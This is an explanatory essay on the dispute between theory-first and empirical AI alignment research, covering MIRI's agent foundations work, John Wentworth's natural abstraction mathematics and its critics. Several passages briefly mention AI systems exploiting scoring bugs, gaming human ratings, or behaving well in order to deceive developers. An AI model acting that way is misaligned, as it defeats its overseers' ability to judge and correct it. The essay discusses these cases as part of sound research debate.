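# Theory-first and empirical alignment research: the dispute over natural abstractions

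## The two approaches, and how the field moved towards experiments

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers. An automatic procedure tunes these numbers on examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. In training by reward, people or other programs score what the network does, and the tuning procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a network represent and compute.

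It is easier to score an agent's behaviour than to specify what its user wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator, which solves the task as scored but isn't what its user wanted. Researchers who agree that this problem could become dangerous in more capable systems disagree about how to work on it. Theory-first researchers seek a general mathematical or conceptual understanding before anyone builds or tests methods. Empirical researchers train, measure and modify existing models, and their work is called prosaic alignment when they assume that advanced AI will resemble those models.

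The dispute between the two approaches often conflates two questions that call for different evidence, namely which kind of work has produced more so far and where the next researcher would contribute more. In a field with six hundred experimenters and a dozen theorists, nearly all the results could come from experiment, and a thirteenth theorist could still add more than another experimenter. The dozen could also have found little because there was little to find. We can't tell from a list of past results which of these is true of alignment research, and much of the argument is about that.

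### Agent foundations

Theory-first alignment research developed largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, as its chief executive Malo Bourgon (2024) recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. From 2013 it worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and agency are.

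The problem of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about best illustrates this work. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts with the opposite case, a man called Alexei who plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. The most complete of them, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. A real AI system is more like Emmy, the paper's other character, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store an accurate model of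 it. Her own decision is also a fact about that world, which complicates her reasoning.

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program with access to its own source code and the code of its world. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". It takes the five if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

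The culprit is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Write □P for "P is provable". The theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

or in words: if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. Now let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it, see that 5 beats 0, and take the five. That makes the first half of P true. The second half comes out true as well, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the agent did not take the ten. So a proof of P would make P true; the agent can prove this much about itself; and by Löb's theorem P therefore has a proof, which the agent finds and acts on. Switching from proofs to probabilities does not obviously help. An agent certain that it will not take the ten must divide zero by zero to work out what taking it would have been worth.

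Nobody expects a commercial AI system to pass up money for this reason, and Demski and Garrabrant reject that reading, since they do not imagine future systems written in formal logic. They worry that "what would happen if I did otherwise" has no settled meaning for an agent inside its world, and that developers who rely on such confused concepts will be in a bad position to understand what they have built. This claim is hard to test because it is about understanding, and a system can choose well even if nobody can define choice. Demski and Garrabrant concede this in a footnote about human brains, which evolution built by brute-force search.

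### Why theory was supposed to come first

MIRI took a theory-first approach partly because there was not much to experiment on at the time. It wrote on its page for the agent foundations agenda that little was known about the design of future smarter-than-human systems, so it would work on concepts likely to be useful whatever the design turned out to be.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) also argued that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, a point that does not depend on the date. They cited an experiment in which a search algorithm, set to design an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have shown this. To trust a system far outside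 its tests, they argued, one needs to know exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second question has to wait until the system exists, but work on the first could begin at once. They used computer chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, and in 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. Nobody can run the full search, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to say why a practical shortcut deserves trust.

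Demski and Garrabrant later put the distrust of testing in mathematical form. Suppose a program must only ever print 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Nobody can understand the code, so the only way to check the program is to watch its output. To be certain that an unknown program of a given length is safe, an observer must watch for longer than any program of that length can run before printing its first 0. That time grows faster than any computable function of the length, and averaging over all programs of that length does not solve the problem. This is a sound argument that watching alone cannot provide a guarantee. It is less clear how far the argument applies to neural networks, because training does not choose blindly from all possible programs, and interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside the network.

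The 2014 agenda immediately met an objection that empirical researchers have pressed ever since. A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before capable machines existed. The reader thought the two would have to evolve together, and that even a primitive prototype was "immensely valuable in thinking about safety". Soares and Fallenstein had already partly agreed. They knew that application often precedes theory, and they allowed that people might reach superintelligence with poorly understood heuristics, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align the result. AI has since advanced largely through such heuristics, and the two sides still disagree about whether a superintelligence built that way could be aligned.

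### Language models, and MIRI's retreat

MIRI soon moved beyond pure theory. In July 2016 it announced that it would spend about half its research time on a new machine learning agenda. It renamed the older programme "Agent Foundations" to distinguish the two, according to an update that month to *Our new technical research agenda overview*. From 2017 most of its effort went into a different project, an engineering-heavy and largely unpublished attempt to build AI on foundations other than gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". He could not say whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

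That failure doesn't count directly against agent foundations, which was a separate line of work. An employee answering questions about *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* still called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", while conceding that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had come to essentially nothing. The evidence offered for that judgment of the team is that its ideas became foundational to discussions of agency, but influencing how people think falls well short of producing a method that makes some system safer.

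Meanwhile, empirical researchers gained large language models to experiment on. These are neural networks that learn to predict text and, with further training, answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI released one as ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly gained 100 million users within two months (MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). Not knowing what advanced AI would look like had been a reason to begin with theory. That reason was now much weaker, because language models were plausible precursors of advanced AI and researchers could measure them.

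The companies that built such models also worked on aligning them. OpenAI published a plan that Rob Bensinger of MIRI summarized as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". This was close to the reverse of the 2014 agenda, which chose its problems partly because delegating them to machines seemed unsafe. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan but praised OpenAI for having one. In 2023 OpenAI launched a Superalignment team to solve the problem in four years, but disbanded it in 2024 after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the team had struggled to get computing power, as MIRI (2024) reported in its June newsletter.

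Bourgon writes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made it look likelier that dangerous AI needed few or no further algorithmic advances. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. They thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time. But politicians and the public had taken the warnings better than MIRI had predicted, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a statement that ranked extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the aim as intergovernmental agreements to stop frontier development "for a very long time".

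The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about agent foundations work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month.

MIRI's reasons do not support reading this as the theorists admitting that the experimenters were right. Bourgon dismisses most of the field's existing work as failing to address the core difficulties. Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, still holds that prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without a science of artificial minds, and he credits interpretability as a possible foundation for one. He had given up hope of finishing in time, because he expects any real understanding of these systems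 to make them more powerful before it makes them safe. One commenter replied with the example of the Wright brothers. In the commenter's account, they worked on gliders, found that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong, and collected their own data, rather than solving steering in theory first. They achieved control quickly once the glider was good enough.

The retreat also drew criticism from people more sympathetic to theory. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) pointed out that the benefit of a pause depends on how the extra time is used, so an organisation campaigning for one has every reason to continue such research. A dissenting note in Bourgon's update argued that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage, and asked for more empirical staff alongside theoretical frameworks that drew on agent foundations. Neither view prevailed, and in September 2026 Yudkowsky,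 Soares and Sabien marked the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the public, by giving away a thousand copies.

### Who works on what

The best recent count, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), is about 600 full-time technical AI safety workers, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. The totals below are summed by category from its table.

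| Category in the 2025 count | Full-time workers at active organisations |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Other theoretical or "provably safe" work | 5 |

Most of the rest fall under a miscellaneous heading that is largely empirical. The table lists MIRI's former team at ten, more than all the surviving agent foundations groups combined.

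These figures are rough guesses that the compiler made from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. One commenter thought the total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low, and others thought the company teams in particular looked too small. The list can also miss theorists who work alone, such as John Wentworth, who is not on it, and some groups listed under interpretability do a good deal of mathematics. But even if the number of theorists were tripled, they would still make up only about one in sixteen researchers.

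Whether the next researcher should choose theory depends on which of the 2014 criteria they stress. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that were both uncrowded and tractable. Theory is now even less crowded relative to the rest of the field, but the people who once believed most in its tractability have left it, because they doubt it is tractable, at least in the time they think remains. Others disagree, including the new Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. RESI wants exact definitions of safety and mechanisms with analysable guarantees, and makes the familiar argument that testing can find failures but cannot show that none are left.

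Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy do the most theoretical work. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, for example, is a theory of reasoning for agents that cannot represent the true state of their world. Yudkowsky and Soares hold similar views, though they now campaign. The next most theoretical are the advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI, who want proofs about how a system will behave, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for formal explanations of what neural networks do. Wentworth works mostly on paper, but his central idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is a claim about the world. He proposes that many different minds learning from the world come to use roughly the same concepts. Researchers in singular learning theory are near the middle, using its mathematics to measure real networks. Alex Turner has moved from theorems about power-seeking to experiments that alter a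 model's activations. Dan Hendrycks, who builds tests and measures of model behaviour, and the alignment teams at Anthropic, which study the models the company itself trains, do the most experimental work.

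## The case for theory first

John Wentworth has made the most detailed case for theory-first research, largely in yearly accounts of what he calls the Plan. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), the first step is to understand agency and abstraction well enough that interpretability works reliably, even on new kinds of system. Researchers would then look through an AI's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal, possibly human values or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). Last, they would "retarget the search" by finding the part of the AI that looks for ways to reach a goal and writing the chosen concept into it.

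To do this safely, they would have to know which numbers inside the AI represent the concept, and whether it matches what people mean even in untested situations. Wentworth hopes for a theorem that would help with both by showing that training and evolution tend to produce internal structures that correspond to particular structures in the environment. If brains and neural networks both have internal structures that correspond to the same structures in the environment, researchers could use those shared structures to translate between human concepts and the AI's.

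The last step also needs a search process that somebody can find and edit. Critics doubt that there will be one, since rules of thumb take less computation than a general search and training favours solutions that take less computation. Wentworth replies that the theorem would still remove the main obstacle to powerful interpretability. That may be true, but without such a search process he would need another way to get from reading an AI's concepts to controlling what it does. His starting point is also disputed. *We are confused about agency* calls the phrase in its title an overstatement, because the phrase implies that people lack even the right concepts to begin talking about agency.

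### Engineering with and without theory

Wentworth answers people who would rather rely on normal engineering by arguing that it depends on theory. Mechanical engineers have Newton's laws, and electrical engineers have Maxwell's equations. With these, they can test a beam or a circuit component by itself and calculate how the parts will behave together, so a new kind of bridge often works the first time. He argues that engineers in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible should have experimented with materials and worked out how structures carry loads, and built the tower only near the end. Building a series of ever taller towers would have been slower.

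An obvious objection is that a lot of engineering came before its theory. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics. Wentworth concedes in *The Plan* (2021) that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He also grants that software engineers rarely get things right the first time, and that this seems even more true of AI.

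Steam engineers, however, could learn from a burst boiler, whereas the tower analogy describes a case where early failures teach little about the final structure. How well the analogy fits depends on how far superhuman AI is from present models. If the distance is small, working up from present models step by step is reasonable. The analogy also gives only limited support to pure theory, because most of the work Wentworth recommends to the tower's builders is experimental, such as loading beams and columns under controlled conditions. It is a good argument against testing whole systems and patching whatever breaks, but it favours an interpretability researcher who wants to understand networks about as much as it favours a mathematician.

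### Where trial and error fails

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that anyone who wants to improve the odds of human survival should work on the problems that iterative design doesn't solve. Iterative design means building a system, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. Companies develop most technology this way without encouragement, so if it works for alignment too, Wentworth argues, people will probably survive even without extra effort.

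Two well-known examples are a sudden jump in capability, which leaves no time for a second try, and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures are more robust. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. He argues that training a model on human ratings has the same problem, because it rewards the model for whatever raters fail to notice. In another example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works. They never think to ask whether it is easy to turn into a bomb, and no test of the generator would prompt them to. Leaded petrol also passed its tests, and its harm took decades to show.

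The weak point is the assumption that problems get solved "by default" wherever iteration can solve them. People still have to do the iterating, and a company in a race may release a system before they finish, so an extra experimenter can matter a great deal even where iteration works. One commenter pointed out that feedback also comes in degrees. Researchers can sometimes find a way to iterate on a problem that seemed to allow none. Wentworth lists finding such ways as worth doing, and many empirical researchers would describe their own work like that.

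Another commenter accepts that the first attempt to align a dangerously capable system must succeed, but says earlier experiments can still teach something. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers a case of this kind, in which developers start with an AI that accepts correction in situations like its training and try to improve it until it accepts correction everywhere. Although the essay is a partial reply to Wentworth, it calls trying to build a corrigible superintelligence "reckless and unwise".

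### Measuring the wrong thing

Iteration also depends on measuring the right thing, and Wentworth thinks that people in a poorly understood field usually don't. Interpretability researchers, for example, choose a unit that is easy to measure, such as a single neuron, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth concludes that they chose the wrong unit, whereas many others conclude that networks are irreducibly messy. He once thought the same of evolved organisms, until he read a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, which shows that gene networks have far more recognisable structure than random wiring would. Alon's evidence is a reason to keep looking for better units, but it does not show that theorists will find them before experimenters do.

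His example of a good definition comes from information theory. Engineers want to be sure that a device does not leak its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the radio output and the signals. An adversary can still recover information. Suppose a signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks Y = X². The correlation is zero, yet Y reveals whether X is 0. The engineers should have used mutual information,

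I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

which is zero only if X and Y are independent. Here it is about 0.92 bits. An adversary who sees only a signal with zero mutual information can learn nothing from it, however clever the analysis.

A measure doesn't have to be exact to be safe. Let U be what people want and V the measure that an AI maximises, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the best option according to V and y is the best according to U, then

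U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

so the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The trouble starts when V is badly wrong in some region, as when Soviet planners judged a nail factory by the number of nails and got huge numbers of useless tacks. A strong optimiser will tend to end up in exactly that region. Wentworth wants theory to supply measures without such regions.

Theorists can choose the wrong concept too, and they have fewer ways to find out. Wentworth admits that ad hoc definitions are the main way inexperienced theorists go wrong. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, is less worried about the lack of experiments and reports never having thought "what I need now is to run an experiment". Altair argues that dangerously powerful agents don't exist yet, that current models don't show the behaviour in question, and that researchers lack understanding of facts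 they already have. Altair's example is Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is in 1936 without experimenting on computers.

Turing had advantages that theorists of agency lack. People had been carrying out calculations by rule for centuries, and other mathematicians soon arrived at equivalent definitions by different routes. A reply to Altair adds that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and that humans and existing models are available for testing a theory of agency. Current models also now routinely work as agents on long tasks, which makes it harder to claim that they don't show the relevant behaviour.

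Wentworth looks for feedback by talking through examples with his collaborator David Lorell. They might ask how their mathematics would apply to a rigid object that one simulation represents as connected particles and another as a grid of cells. If an idea holds up, they code a toy version in a few days. These tests can expose a flaw. When Wentworth tried to find a simple probabilistic model inside a set of equations for how *E. coli* bacteria move towards food, the answer was so unstable that the definition had clearly left something out. But he has had little success with harder cases. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he reported that attempts to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, basically did not work. He also wrote that theory was going faster than he had expected and practice slower, which he called a potential red flag.

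### Bottlenecks and streetlights

Wentworth does not expect events to follow his plan closely, so he looks for obstacles that many different plans share. Someone trying to invent a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would work, but better ways to see the electric fields inside a material would have helped with nearly any design. He thinks abstraction is a shared obstacle of this kind in alignment. Interpretability researchers need to understand abstraction to know what they are looking for in a network. Anyone who wants an AI to keep a tree healthy, rather than just convince the owner that it is, needs a way to connect the owner's idea of the tree to something in the world. Even defining how a bacterium copies itself requires deciding what counts as a copy.

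This is sensible advice under uncertainty, and experimenters could probably accept it more easily than the rest of the case. The choice of abstraction is more debatable. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had converged on roughly the same problem, but three theorists in one small community could easily overlook the same things.

Wentworth accuses the rest of the field of something similar in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), where he compares most researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting an AI to report what it really knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on having AIs debate each other, produces some toy results, and keeps his funding. As this happens again and again, he argues, the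 field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter. He adds that many newcomers glimpse the hard problem, see no way to start, and turn away. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc.

Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could still be the right ones under this model, but he assumes they are not. He refers doubters to other essays, including one in which Soares argues that current proposals neglect the sharp left turn. One reviewer complained that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensible attention to what is tractable. The model applies to theorists as well. A theorem about a toy system is also a tangible result, and the assumptions that make it provable may also remove the difficulty. Wentworth's mathematics gave him a way to approach abstraction, which makes it an important problem for him to work on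 and also one of the easier ones.

### Handing the work to AI

The kind of alignment research people choose now could matter even if AI can later do the research itself. Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that human understanding would still be the main limit. He compares someone who asks an AI to solve alignment to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Such a person would not know what to ask for, could not tell a good answer from a plausible one, and might never notice that anything had gone wrong. The best remedy, he argues, is for them to learn more about the subject, and even partial knowledge helps.

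A reviewer of the essay replied that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, even someone who had solved alignment could not convince anyone, and the reviewer doubted that this is the case. If nobody can tell good alignment research from bad, theorists can't reliably judge their own work either. The reviewer still thought outsourcing would need small steps, a lot of reflection and safeguards against deception that nobody yet knows how to build.

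In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof than about automating conceptual research, and he hopes the first kind will help to automate the second. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he adds that difficulty evaluating research also holds back the automation of other sciences, so companies have a commercial reason to work on the problem, though they might solve it too late for alignment.

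Two studies from August 2026 fit Carlsmith's division. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. They reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But these failures were already well characterised and measurable, and Wentworth thinks the hard part is knowing what to look for.

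AI did less well at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With so few pairs, random guessing would typically score within about five points of 50 per cent, so 60 per cent is not a strong result. The labels also come from experts, so a model could get a perfect score while sharing their mistakes. On this evidence, people can't yet safely leave the choice of research directions to AI. This supports Wentworth's claim that human judgement is still a limit, but it doesn't show that theory is the best way to improve it.

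AI has become very good at proving theorems. This ought to help alignment theorists, who spend much longer on each round of theory than on coding toy models. They could try many definitions and quickly see which ones yield the theorems they want. AI's progress also weakens the objection that theory is too slow, which is a large part of why MIRI gave up on it.

AI's ability to prove theorems helps less with choosing definitions. An AI could prove beyond doubt that a radio signal has zero correlation with a secret, and the adversary would still read the secret from it. If proofs become easy to produce, more of the remaining work will be deciding what to prove, and the *TASTE* results are a poor sign for handing that decision to AI as well. AI agents also make experiments easier to run, so it isn't clear that theory gains ground on experiment.

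### Wentworth's forecasts

In 2021 Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance of working before AI killed everyone. His median estimate was that advanced AI would arrive in 10 to 15 years, and he expected the field to agree on its basic questions and tools within about five. A year later he was slightly more optimistic. He disclosed that in 2021 he had privately estimated the work would take eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice. He also gave a 40 per cent chance that the field would turn mainly to decoding the internal language of neural networks within a year or two.

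By *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) he had largely given up on the field, and he put the odds of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%". He did not blame the mathematics, which he thought had gone far better than he would have expected in 2020 from two people. But he and Lorell reckoned they needed to become three or four times as productive to be on track, and they had spent three or four months on an image editor that taught them little. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he describes natural latents as a major foothold but the search for the next one as "wide open, very exploratory". The eight-year schedule allowed three years for concepts, so most of that exploring should have been over by then.

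His forecasts about AI have also mattered. At the end of 2024, his best guess was that people were too excited about the new reasoning models. If he was right, he expected about ten more years and probably a slump in AI within a year or so. If he was wrong, he expected AI that could improve itself in two or three years, and thought any good outcome would probably require handing a lot of alignment research to AI. No slump came, so his argument about outsourcing alignment research to AI matters more. In the 2025 update he still plans to work on foundations until very late, because he expects human understanding to be the main limit even if AI does some of the work. Others who do theory are less sure that more people should join them. *My research agenda in agent foundations* rates slowing AI down as a better use of one more person than theory, except for people whose particular talent is theory.

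### Other theory-first programmes

Vanessa Kosoy wants guarantees about AI like the ones learning theorists already prove about simpler algorithms. These guarantees typically bound an agent's regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the reward it would have got had it known its environment from the start. The proofs usually assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which is unrealistic for an agent inside a world larger than itself. In Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expectation over the set. The agent can learn that every second digit of a sequence is zero while assuming nothing about the others. Commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, Kosoy calls the broad goals of agent foundations "load-bearing" for any serious approach, but faults MIRI for giving too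 little attention to earlier research. The main objection to her agenda is that it doesn't account for how companies build and train language models. The theory is meant to be general, but somebody will have to show that a real network meets the assumptions of the theorems.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, looks for "heuristic arguments" about what networks do. These are formal, like proofs, but new information can overturn them. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when A and B are both 1, and each is 1 half the time. If nothing is known to connect A and B, the best estimate is that the circuit outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If A and B turn out to be copies of the same input, the estimate rises to a half. ARC hopes to automate this reasoning for whole networks, to estimate the chance of rare and disastrous outputs that ordinary testing would miss, or to notice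 when a model behaves well for an unfamiliar reason. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) objects that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and "dumb hacks", and predicts that progress in alignment will too. That track record is a fair reason for doubt, but hacks that improve average performance may not help much with a failure that occurs once in a billion runs.

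Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI, among them David Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, want every powerful system to come with a checkable argument that it is safe. This requires a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. This programme may gain more than any other theory-first programme from AI that proves theorems. The usual objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. Nobody knows how to describe the behaviour of people and societies in enough detail to prove that an AI's advice won't harm them. Advocates can start with narrower jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid, where the relevant physics is well understood. That could make some very useful systems safe, but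 it would not show how to align a general-purpose AI that talks to people.

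## Natural abstractions and selection theorems: the mathematics, the critics and the tests

John Wentworth's standard example of a natural abstraction is a box of gas. Each collision multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of the molecules' speeds. If it multiplied the error by ten, someone who knew the speeds to one part in 10²⁰ would lose track of them after about twenty collisions, which in ordinary air takes a few billionths of a second. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box, so only those remain useful for predicting the gas. This limit comes from the gas itself, so it would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that everyday concepts such as trees and windows are somewhat like these quantities, though nothing about a tree is conserved as strictly as energy.

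Wentworth's Telephone Theorem generalises the example. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let X₀ be the original message and Xₙ what the nth player hears. Each player hears only the previous one, so the mutual information I(X₀;Xₙ) can't rise along the line. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Far enough down the line, then, players pass on nearly everything they know about the original message, so information that travels a long way must be almost perfectly conserved, like the energy of the gas.

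### Natural latents

The Telephone Theorem describes only the limit of an infinite chain. Wentworth and Lorell now use a definition that also suits finite systems, given in *Natural Latents* (2025). It concerns two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that a mind infers. Λ is a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ (mediation) and either of them alone is enough to determine Λ, at least approximately (redundancy). For example, the temperature of a gas is a natural latent of two well-separated chunks of it. A thermometer in either chunk gives the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by studying the molecules in the other.

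The central theorem is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly. Let V be any variable that someone can compute from X₁ and also from X₂, so that V = f(X₁) = g(X₂). Let Λ be any variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Then for every value v,

P(V = v | Λ) = P(f(X₁) = v and g(X₂) = v | Λ) = P(V = v | Λ)²

The first equality holds because f(X₁) and g(X₂) always agree. They are also independent given Λ, so their probabilities multiply to give the square. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so Λ determines V.

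When the conditions hold only approximately, knowing Λ leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about V, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Here ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and ε_red is the larger of the uncertainties about V that remain when only X₁ or only X₂ is known.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches. The batches are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. How well redundancy holds depends on the size of the batches. After a single flip, the likelier bias has probability 0.8, and the remaining doubt is

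−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

After ten flips with k heads, the odds in favour of the higher bias are 4^(2k−10) to 1. Five heads leave one full bit of uncertainty about the bias, but this happens less than 3 per cent of the time, and six heads give odds of 16 to 1. The average uncertainty over all outcomes is about 0.065 bits, so the bias is a fairly good natural latent for two ten-flip batches but a poor one for two single flips.

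Many useful latent variables are more like the single flips. Factor analysis explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) studies it as a minimal model of networks that generate data. Even when researchers know the number of factors and have settled the other usual ambiguities, the data still don't fully determine the factors.

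### Translating between two minds

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to work out when one mind can express its concepts in terms of another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, divide the world into those two parts in the same way, and each have a latent variable that makes the parts independent. Their models can otherwise differ completely. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, then Bob's variable determines it. For example, if Alice's variable is the bias of the coin and each batch has ten flips, any variable Bob could be using leaves at most 2 × 0.065 = 0.13 bits of doubt about the bias. With one flip per batch the bound is 1.44 bits, which is useless because there was only one bit of doubt to begin with.

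Redundancy is also necessary for Alice's guarantee. Bob can use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since conditioning on either one trivially makes the two parts independent. The guarantee therefore holds for every variable Bob could choose only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

This step also exposes a weakness in the guarantee. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable, he has only a recording and no concepts. Alice can compute her variable from the recording, but she has to do all the work herself. Similarly, a neural network might determine the concept of a tree only in the sense that an interpretability researcher could, with enough effort, calculate it from the activations.

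Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if one can compute the same quantity from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. Nobody has shown that human values come close to meeting these conditions. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update doubts that concepts like love and humour, which depend on how human minds work, would be natural for an AI.

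### The 2023 critiques

Two critiques in 2023 found Wentworth's mathematics much less complete than he had suggested. Nate Soares had independently hoped for such a theory and liked Wentworth's intuitions, but the theorem he was shown needed infinitely many variables, and he couldn't get a finite version from Wentworth. Soares wanted a finite version because he was trying to understand concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows. He also examined a theorem that Wentworth hoped would show that natural abstractions have a simple mathematical form. The theorem assumes that a small summary of the data exists, but Soares thought this was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

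In a longer review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner also objected to infinite limits. How fast a gear spins matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of what information remains at infinite distance would leave it out.

Their objection about the choice of variables is harder to answer. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, either particle's position, X₁ or X₂, reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics gives a reason to prefer variables that each describe one place, and that mixing distant places is unnatural. Jenner was not convinced, because physicists routinely use centres of mass.

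The reviewers also pointed out that the theorems concern information and ignore how a mind represents it. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but only someone with the key or unlimited computing power can use it. If an AI's concepts relate to human ones in that way, carrying the same information hardly helps. Wentworth fully agreed and said this was now his main work. He also conceded that he had been overexcited when he treated one key claim as basically proven, and later that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

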